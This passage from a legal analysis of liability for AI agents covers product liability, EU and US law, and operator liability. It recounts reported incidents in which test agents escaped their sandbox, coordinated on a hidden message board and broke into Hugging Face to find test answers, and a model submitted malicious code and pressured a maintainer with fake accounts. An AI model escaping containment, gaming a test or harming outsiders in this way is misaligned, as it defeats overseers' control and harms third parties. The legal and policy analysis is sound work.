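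Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2 percent or 2 percent, and the higher estimate would raise the bill from $2 billion to $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate earlier and with less information, because a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a company could still owe the larger amount because of an uncertain estimate.

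The scheme also depends on small failures coming before large ones. Weil accepts that it would do little to restrain a developer that expected no near misses. A developer might also learn to prevent the small incidents that end in court without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would reduce the punitive damages where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would not reduce the risk of the large one.

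### Dynamite, tigers and coding agents

Courts could adopt strict liability, without the punitive damages, by extending their existing doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities. The doctrine covers uncommon activities that carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

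Strict liability can apply even when a criminal causes the harm. In 1973, thieves who had stolen explosives from a storage site near Anchorage, Alaska, blew up the site to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable in 1978. It ruled that the thieves' crime did not excuse the companies because break-ins at such sites were common enough to foresee.

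A hospital would struggle to show that a coding agent is like a store of explosives, because the danger must remain even when everyone takes care. Ransomware reaches a hospital because a user chose to attack it, whereas stored dynamite can explode without anyone doing wrong. Courts have refused to treat the sale of handguns as abnormally dangerous for much the same reason. The common use of coding agents also weakens the claim. And since the doctrine covers physical harm, the hospital would have to argue again that locking its servers damaged them.

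Weil avoids part of this problem by defining the activity more narrowly, as training and deploying AI systems that their makers cannot predict or control. Only a few companies do this at the frontier. This definition fits the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test and broke into Hugging Face much better than it fits the hospital's case, in which the agent did what its user wanted.

### Why product liability still requires a defect

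Product liability is the most familiar form of strict liability, but it is much narrower than Weil's rule because the victim must show that the product was defective. If one bottle leaves the factory with a crack, the manufacturer is liable however careful its inspections were. If the complaint is about the design of every bottle, courts need some way to decide whether that design was defective.

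In some states, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts in other states weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, and many require the victim to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. Weighing the cost of a safer design against the harm it would prevent is close to what a jury does in a negligence case, so design-defect claims mostly work like negligence claims even though they are classed as strict liability.

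The victim must also show that the software is a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It said aeronautical charts are different because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be more like a chart.

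The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* made a similar distinction. She treated the chatbot app as a product for the mother's claims about defects in the app, but not for her claims about the ideas its characters expressed. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes two earlier decisions that show the difference. A Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone. A Connecticut court refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as one when a mother claimed that it had inspired a player to stab her son. Ransomware does its damage by running, whatever ideas its code expresses, so a hospital's claim should be closer to the Lyft case.

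The same judge let the mother sue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had supplied AI technology and helped build it into the app. If other courts follow *Garcia*, the developer in the hospital's case could be liable for a defect in the model even though the small product company sold the finished agent.

Because *Garcia* settled, these points rest on a single trial judge's ruling. Two newer cases in Florida could test them. The family of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting sued OpenAI in May 2026, partly for defective design. They allege that ChatGPT should have refused to help plan the attack and passed the conversations to a human reviewer.

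Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls ChatGPT a product and alleges that it fails all the usual tests because it is less safe than consumers expect, its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have designed it differently. The complaint is mostly about self-harm, violence and children. Its alternative designs are vague, such as leaving out the harmful features and listening to OpenAI's own scientists, and a hospital suing over malware would need to propose something more specific. OpenAI moved the case to a federal court in July, and Florida asked the judge to send it back.

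### Whether an agent that obeys a criminal is defective

An agent that writes effective ransomware on request works well in the ordinary sense, because it does what its user expects. The fertiliser used to bomb the World Trade Center in 1993 also did what the bombers expected. The centre's owner sued the fertiliser makers, arguing that they could have made a version that was harder to explode. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the fertiliser was safe when it left the factory and the terrorists had turned it into a bomb.

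The hospital can answer that the agent delivered the bomb. It can also argue that a model that writes ransomware has departed from its intended design, since large developers train their models to refuse such requests and publish policies that forbid it. American law treats a departure from intended design as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle, and holds the manufacturer liable no matter how careful it was. If courts accepted this argument, the hospital would have something close to true strict liability.

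Courts may well not accept that a failed refusal is a manufacturing defect. Such a defect affects one unit, like a cracked bottle, while every customer of a hosted model uses the same weights. A refusal that works 99 times in 100 therefore looks more like a limitation of the whole design. The hospital would then need to describe a better design, and its chances of winning would depend on what the user typed. Refusing an open request for a program to extort a hospital would have hardly affected honest customers, but a design that refused a series of innocent-looking requests spread over several weeks would also have refused a great many programmers.

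That result is nearly the same as under negligence. Only a rule that doesn't require a defect would help a hospital whose attacker had disguised his requests.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's rewritten product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it as a hosted service, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Models already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantially updated model counts as a new product. Because developers replace their models every few months, most hosted agents will soon come under the new rules.

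Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The directive's example is a machine operator whose attention wanders, which is very different from someone using a coding agent for extortion. A victim might do better to argue that the developer broke a mandatory safety rule, since the court must presume a defect if that rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but courts would have to decide whether a breach of that duty triggers the presumption.

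The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that Weil's rule would not allow.

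The developer owes the same amount even if a criminal contributed to the damage. The directive's example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. This provision helps victims only if they first show that the product was defective, even though the agent followed its user's instructions.

A hospital chain could not claim under the directive for its $50 million loss, because only natural persons can claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a hospital's servers, and data used for professional purposes, such as patient records. A nurse could still claim for family photographs lost from her own infected laptop.

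The stroke patient whose ambulance had to go elsewhere is in a much better position because a natural person with a physical injury can seek compensation for the resulting lost earnings and care costs. If a health insurer has already paid for the treatment, it can take over that part of the claim. The patient would still have to persuade a court that the agent was defective and that the delay made the injury worse.

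Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 product liability act. A patient in a country that misses the deadline can't sue a developer under the directive itself, because an EU directive does not impose duties on private companies until a state enacts it. The patient could ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or sue the state for being late.

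The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful to the hospital. It covered claims based on fault, and companies could have used it as well as individuals. It would have made it easier for claimants to get evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European hospitals are left with each country's ordinary law of negligence.

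### Bills in Congress and Rhode Island

American legislators have proposed several kinds of developer liability, but few of the proposals would impose strict liability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, though experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators. A victim suing over a badly designed system would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A separate claim would cover systems that are unreasonably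 dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Requests for malware are foreseeable, so this wording favors victims more than the EU's does.

The hospital still might not benefit. Under the bill, which has not become law, the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue. In 2012, the Supreme Court interpreted "individual" in another statute to mean only a human being.

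Hawley returned to the subject after AI agents broke into government websites and private companies in 2026. At a Senate hearing on September 30, he said a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress at the same hearing to adopt strict liability for developers.

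The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced, would still require proof of fault. According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would amend the CFAA to make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. This is in effect a negligence standard. The bill could still be the most useful of these to the hospital, which could then sue a careless developer under the CFAA as well as the user.

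Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act, drafted by Representative Lori Trahan in the House, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A Senate draft does include strict liability, alongside negligence and warranty claims. But it would also override the states' own rules on AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

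Rhode Island has come closest to Weil's idea, with a 2025 bill that he publicly supported. The bill would have made developers strictly liable for harm to people who were not using the system. It excluded harm that a user caused intentionally or negligently, so it would not have helped a ransomware victim. Its Senate sponsor, Victoria Gu, told What's Up Newp (2025) that it focused narrowly on accidents, where a system does something harmful that its user did not intend. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), the House version, also gave developers a defence if the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job.

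A new version in 2026, *H 8052*, would make developers liable regardless of the care they took, except for defamation. FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to the House Judiciary Committee on February 27.

### Useful releases and open-weight models

Technology companies oppose these bills, arguing that they would stop useful products. A developer that pays for every attack saves money each time it prevents one, so Gilrein (2026) was mistaken when he testified against the Rhode Island bill for the industry group TechNet that liability without regard to care removes the incentive to invest in safety. He argued more convincingly that courts usually reserve strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, and that people use general-purpose AI in nearly every part of the economy.

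Weil answers that the rule discourages a release only when the risks are greater than the benefits. He would have the government directly subsidise the benefits that Ramakrishnan says developers can't charge for, and he notes that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies. Subsidies work better for medical research than for security testing, because a general research grant gives the developer no reason to answer a particular tester's next request.

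Open-weight models are a harder case for strict liability. A developer that gives its model away can't spread a $50 million loss among subscribers, suspend a user or recall the weights. The Rhode Island bill also counts anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as a developer, which could include a student. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that the models help defenders. Unlimited liability might have much the same effect as a ban for all developers except the richest companies and those beyond the reach of American courts.

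Weil would accept some of this. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a weapon. A company chooses to give up control of a model when it releases it openly, and it should consider beforehand what strangers will do with it. This argument is reasonable for a large company releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, but much less so for a university releasing a small model.

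The EU directive makes roughly that distinction. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. The exemption does not cover a company that charges for a model, or that takes users' personal data in exchange for it and uses the data for anything other than improving the software. Models whose licences restrict who may use them may not count as open source. When a company builds a commercial coding agent on an exempt model, the company is liable for the model's defects, and the people who released the model are not.

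## Holding whoever runs the agent liable for what it does

A coding agent built on a free model still has an operator, meaning whoever runs it. The operator chooses the agent's task, which networks and passwords it can use, and whether to monitor its work. An operator can be a bank that uses an agent to maintain its software, a person running one on a laptop, or a developer testing its own model. Supporters of operator liability would treat the agent's acts as the operator's own. If the bank's agent broke into a hospital's network, the bank would owe the hospital as much as if an employee had done it.

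The best argument for this rule is that companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing staff with software. Suppose a travel company wants a rival's customers. If a salesman steals the rival's customer list to win them, the travel company will probably have to pay, even if no manager ordered the theft. If the company gives an agent the same goal, the agent might steal the list without anyone at the company knowing or intending it. Unless the law attributes the theft to the company, the company keeps the new customers and the rival bears the loss.

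Operators also control some of the easiest precautions. They can give an agent read-only access to a database, cut off its internet access, or require a person to approve risky commands. The developer may have millions of customers and can't know which of the bank's servers would cause the most harm if an agent damaged them.

Contract law already works this way. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law that binds a company to the contracts its software makes, even if no employee looked at them.

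The rule is harsher on a shop owner who pays $20 a month for an agent. The owner didn't train the model, can't inspect it and may not understand the permissions they grant the agent. Supporters can reply that employers are liable for their employees without knowing what those employees are thinking, and that an owner who must pay for the agent's break-ins will be more careful about giving it a password. This argument is stronger for a bank with a security department than for the shop.

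### Vicarious liability without an employee

Vicarious liability can make a careful employer pay even when the employee disobeyed orders. In 1963, a drunken sailor returning at night to a US Coast Guard ship in a Brooklyn dry dock turned wheels that let water into the dock and partly sank it. Nobody had told him to do it, and it did the Coast Guard no good. A federal appeals court still held the government liable in 1968, because sailors had to cross the dock at all hours and some damage of this kind was foreseeable.

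By the same reasoning, a company that gives an agent difficult tasks and broad access could be liable if the agent breaks into a computer system to finish a task, whatever its instructions were.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to a coding agent because it passes on a liability that the worker already has. The sailor had committed a wrong, and the government had to answer for it. A coding agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong, and there is no liability to pass on. A court could instead ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human employee had done the same thing. That would be a new rule, though, and judges may prefer to leave it to legislators.

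A court that accepted the comparison would still have to decide what kind of worker the agent resembles. A company that hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber, usually isn't liable for the plumber's carelessness, because the plumber decides how to do the work. An operator could say the same about an agent that another company trained, hosts and updates. But an agent, unlike a plumber, can't pay damages or buy insurance, so treating it as a contractor would leave the victim with only the developer to pursue.

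The simplest alternative is to treat the agent as equipment. When Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement discounts, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded the passenger about C$650. However, the tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Companies are not automatically liable for all the harm their equipment causes, so a victim who relies on this comparison will usually have to prove negligence. Treating the agent as an employee would make the operator liable even if the operator was not at fault.

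### What AB 316 changes

California has ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section leaves other defences open. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person or company. If the shop owner's agent exploits a flaw in a competitor's website, the owner cannot argue in defence that the agent acted alone, but can argue that nobody would have expected a price-checking task to end in a break-in, and that the developer should have trained the agent better.

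AB 316 also doesn't create a new right to sue. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of an existing claim, including any required mental state. A company that says it didn't know about the attack is denying part of the plaintiff's case, which is different from blaming the AI. AB 316 therefore helps victims most in negligence claims, which don't require knowledge of the attack, and least in claims under hacking laws, which do. Lawyers are now arguing over this in the first large case of an agent attacking without instructions.

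### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents worked in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they could get software packages from an internal server.

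Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

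The agents held these discussions on the package server. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had started leaving notes there for other agents, and the notes grew into a message board. By May 26, some agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access around that time.

On June 26, agents took administrator control of the server. The next day, responders traced a security alert to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

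Between July 11 and July 13, agents got into Hugging Face's infrastructure using passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

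Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. On July 20, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

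OpenAI concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. OpenAI wrote this account when it could expect lawsuits, so its admissions deserve more trust than its explanations.

### Who has sued OpenAI

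The first suit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, rather than from Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action, which he attributed to "structural reasons".

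LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer-crime law. The section covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer. The quoted phrase fits an operator like OpenAI well, since it started the agents that accessed the computers. LASST uses AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents acted alone.

Section 502 lets the owners of the affected computers sue, and LASST isn't one of them. It therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST says its staff took dozens of hours away from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the intrusion. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association whose staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding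 to an insurer's policy. LASST has a plausible case for standing, but OpenAI can argue that briefing people on AI safety is the group's ordinary work.

LASST is asking for a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through agents. It is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded information from OpenAI. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition alleges that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, although OpenAI says the model was for internal use only. On September 28, Florida asked the judge in its existing suit over ChatGPT to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

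California sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state wants a court order, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Some of these agents allegedly reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses in other organisations' systems.

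A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health. The claim suits a state because the state doesn't have to own a damaged computer to bring it. Local governments in California used it against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and three of the companies agreed to pay $305 million in 2019. That paint ended up in huge numbers of houses, but OpenAI can reply that a break-in at Hugging Face harmed only one company. The state will have to show that the danger extended to the public.

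The penalty would not compensate Hugging Face, and its size depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though judges can award much less.

California's complaint goes further than OpenAI's report in places, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleging that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The technical report gives more credit to OpenAI's own alert on July 19. But the agents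 had already entered and left Hugging Face by then, so the difference may not matter much to a court.

OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him describing the company's response as extensive and transparent. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke in. No court has ruled on the accusations that it knew beforehand, deceived the public and obstructed the investigation.

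On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a wider suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that they want to block further work on the most advanced models. They too rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit is easier to file because it doesn't depend on any one intrusion, but it is probably harder to win, since a judge can much more readily order one company to isolate its tests than order an industry to stop development.

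### Whether an unprompted attack can break the CFAA

At the September Senate hearing where he called for strict liability, Paul Ohm also suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion. He said the result would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession.

He is right about the employee. An employee who did what the agents did would have intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers without authorisation, which is the core of a CFAA offence. American courts would probably hold the company criminally liable too, since a corporation is liable for crimes that employees commit within their jobs and partly for its benefit. In 1972, a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for an illegal boycott even though a purchasing agent had disobeyed his instructions.

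But the experiment assumes a person with a guilty mind, and the actual case may not involve one. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, who would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present statute. Under the department's manual, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI could say that nobody there knew its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after they had left.

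Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that only the first company whose agents escaped could use this defence, by saying it did not know they could escape. After several incidents, he argues, no company can claim that, so one that lets it happen again does so at least knowingly.

Bailey has the better reading of the CFAA for the July intrusion. The statute requires intentional access, and knowing that an agent can break into other people's computers is different from knowing that it is doing so. A company that repeats a risky test may be reckless or careless, but neither is enough to prove intent.

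Kajunju's argument gets stronger as incidents accumulate. The law often treats people as knowing something if they are practically certain of it. If one test run in 20 led to a break-in on an outside computer, a company that started 200 more would expect ten break-ins. The Supreme Court's decisions in *Taamneh* and *Cox* protect companies that know only the statistics about their customers, but here the company would be running its own agents on tasks it had set. More than 80 losses of control might support such a claim, depending on when OpenAI learned of each one and how many involved outside computers.

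Wilful blindness could fill part of the gap. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Under *Global-Tech*, wilful blindness requires the defendant to have believed that the fact was highly probable, so recklessness is not enough.

OpenAI's report contains evidence for and against LASST's allegation. A team had seen agents reach the internet in May, staff let the test continue in June, and the company restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. But responders investigated both alerts, blocked the flaws they found and reported one of them to the server software's maker. OpenAI's staff seem more likely to have underestimated the problem than to have avoided learning about it. LASST's allegation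 would be much stronger if, for example, internal messages showed that an engineer had warned in early July that the agents were probably attacking outsiders, and a manager had told the team not to check.

It may also matter that different people knew different things. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine what a bank's employees knew about a reporting rule and a customer's withdrawals. LASST could try to do the same with what the team observed in May and what the responders found in July. Other courts have been reluctant to infer intent this way, because a company's employees can together know every relevant fact without any of them having decided to do wrong.

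A bolder approach would attribute what the agents' own reasoning shows to whoever runs them. LASST's complaint cites an independent review by the research nonprofit METR, which found agents reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that, a court would attribute the knowledge to the employer. No court has done the same with a model's reasoning.

The nearest precedent is Singapore's *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The judges looked at the programmer's state of mind to decide whether the seller knew that the buyers had made a mistake. That approach worked because the program followed fixed rules, so the programmer's expectations explained what it did. It is harder to apply to the agents, because nobody at OpenAI wrote their plan to enter Hugging Face.

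Section 502 of California's law avoids some of these problems, because a person can break it by causing access without doing the accessing. But it still requires the person to act knowingly, and AB 316 does not remove that requirement. The AI Agent Accountability Act, Hawley and Murphy's Senate bill, would end much of the dispute by requiring only that a developer should have known. For now, Hugging Face's best claim for damages is probably negligence. Its lawyers would have to show that a careful operator would have stopped the tests in June or restarted them later, and OpenAI's admission about early signals would help.

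### When the vendor runs the tool

Courts have had less trouble with intent when a company designed its software to enter other people's computers. In 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus spyware had reached about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp's servers. NSO sold Pegasus to governments and argued that its customers operated it. Evidence in the case showed that a customer needed to do little more than enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest.

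In December 2024, a federal judge in California held NSO liable under the CFAA and section 502. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation.

WhatsApp's case against NSO undermines the claim that only the customer runs the tool when a vendor hosts a coding agent. Like NSO's customers, someone who asks the agent to break into a hospital's network supplies a target and leaves most of the work to the company's system. But NSO's engineers designed Pegasus to get into phones without permission, and they studied WhatsApp to find a way through it. A company that sells a general coding agent hasn't chosen to attack anyone. The reasoning behind NSO's liability therefore applies most naturally to companies that sell automated hacking as a service.

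*Amazon v. Perplexity* involves an agent with a lawful purpose. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued it in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and got around a technical block within a day. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the customer and should have the same permissions as the customer.

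In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. She found that Amazon would probably prove a violation of the CFAA and section 502, because the customers had permitted the access but Amazon had not. An appeals court then put the order on hold, so the ruling is not a secure precedent.

If the ruling survives, it will matter to operators for two reasons. The judge treated the agent's access as Perplexity's own, even though a customer had requested each purchase. Amazon's warnings also gave Perplexity the knowledge that prosecutors would struggle to prove in the Hugging Face case. A website owner who discovers an agent breaking in should tell its operator in writing at once, because anything the operator lets the agent do afterwards will be much easier to describe as intentional. This won't help much if the attack is over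 before the owner knows whose agent it was.

### When someone else runs the developer's model

OpenAI had trained the models and was also running the test, so nobody needed to divide the blame. A case from the same month is harder because one organization trained the model and another ran the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

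The institute was the operator. It chose the scenario, left internet access on and ran the model without its cyber safeguards. Under a strict operator rule, the institute would have had to pay for any damage the code did to the project, and Anthropic would have owed nothing. Defenders of the rule would say this is correct, because the institute could have prevented the episode by cutting the internet connection.

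Yet the institute had no control over how the model learned to behave, and some of its later findings suggest that the developer bears some responsibility. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic itself called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

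OpenAI's experiments suggest that an operator's choices can greatly affect how an agent behaves. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its commercial coding agent. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than its experiments, but a reduction that large would be hard to dismiss.

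The two sets of results are compatible, because carefully built instructions and controls may have a large effect even if telling a model that a target is real has little. But in the Codex experiment, the developer had written the instructions and software that made the difference, and an ordinary customer mostly accepts the product's defaults. This is a good reason to let victims sue both the developer and the operator, and to give the operator a claim against the developer when the operator used the product as recommended.

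A victim of the institute's test might also struggle to sue the institute in an American court, because foreign governments are immune from many American lawsuits. NSO tried to claim its government customers' immunity, but an appeals court refused because NSO was a private company. The institute, as a British government body, would have a much stronger claim to immunity, and the victim might then be able to sue only Anthropic.

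### What contracts do with the loss

A contract between a developer and an operator determines which of them bears the loss after one has paid, usually through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. The contract doesn't bind the victim, who can sue whichever of them the law makes liable.

AI companies' standard business terms tend to favour the seller. The seller commonly promises to defend customers against copyright claims over the model's output, but not against claims that an agent broke into a computer. The customer often must indemnify the seller for claims arising from the customer's own product or from prohibited uses. Most terms also cap what the seller owes the customer, often at a year's fees, and exclude lost profits.

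Suppose a bank pays $240,000 a year for an agent. The agent damages a supplier's network while doing lawful work, and the bank pays the supplier $10 million. If the contract caps the seller's liability at one year's fees, the bank could recover at most $240,000, or 2.4 percent of its payment to the supplier, even if poor training caused the attack. A large bank might negotiate a higher cap, but a small company that clicks "accept" cannot, and it may not realise it has taken on the risk.

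Such clauses weaken the argument that it doesn't matter whom the victim sues because the companies can divide the loss among themselves. If the law makes the operator liable first, the operator will often be left with the loss. Courts do limit what sellers can exclude. California, for example, does not enforce a clause that shields a party from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. But few agent incidents would fall under that exception, since nobody seems to have wanted the break-in even in the Hugging Face case.

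An indemnity is also limited by what the company that gave it can pay. The small product company in the hospital's case may have promised to cover the developer for everything its customers do, but with $2 million in assets, it could pay only 4 percent of a $50 million judgment before it went bankrupt, and the developer would have to pay the rest.

### The hospital and the solvent operator

Operator liability would not get the hospital any more money in the original case. The operator is the user, who chose the task and ran the agent, and he has $100,000. The hospital could already sue him for the full $50 million, so a rule that treats the agent's acts as his own would only add a second legal ground for damages he can't pay.

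The hospital could argue that the product company was an operator too. The company's servers ran the loop in which the agent wrote and tested the ransomware, and its engineers had decided what the agent could do without approval. *WhatsApp v. NSO* gives this argument some support. But the company had not picked the hospital or built its agent for extortion, and treating every hosted service as the operator of its customers' agents would in effect make those services strictly liable. Even if the hospital won, the user and the product company could pay only a small part of its loss.

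The result is very different if the agent was doing lawful work for a company that can pay. Suppose a health insurer with $2 billion in assets tells an agent to collect missing records from hospitals. When one hospital's system rejects the request, the agent breaks in and disables the hospital's network while copying files. The hospital again loses $50 million, though nobody wanted to harm it.

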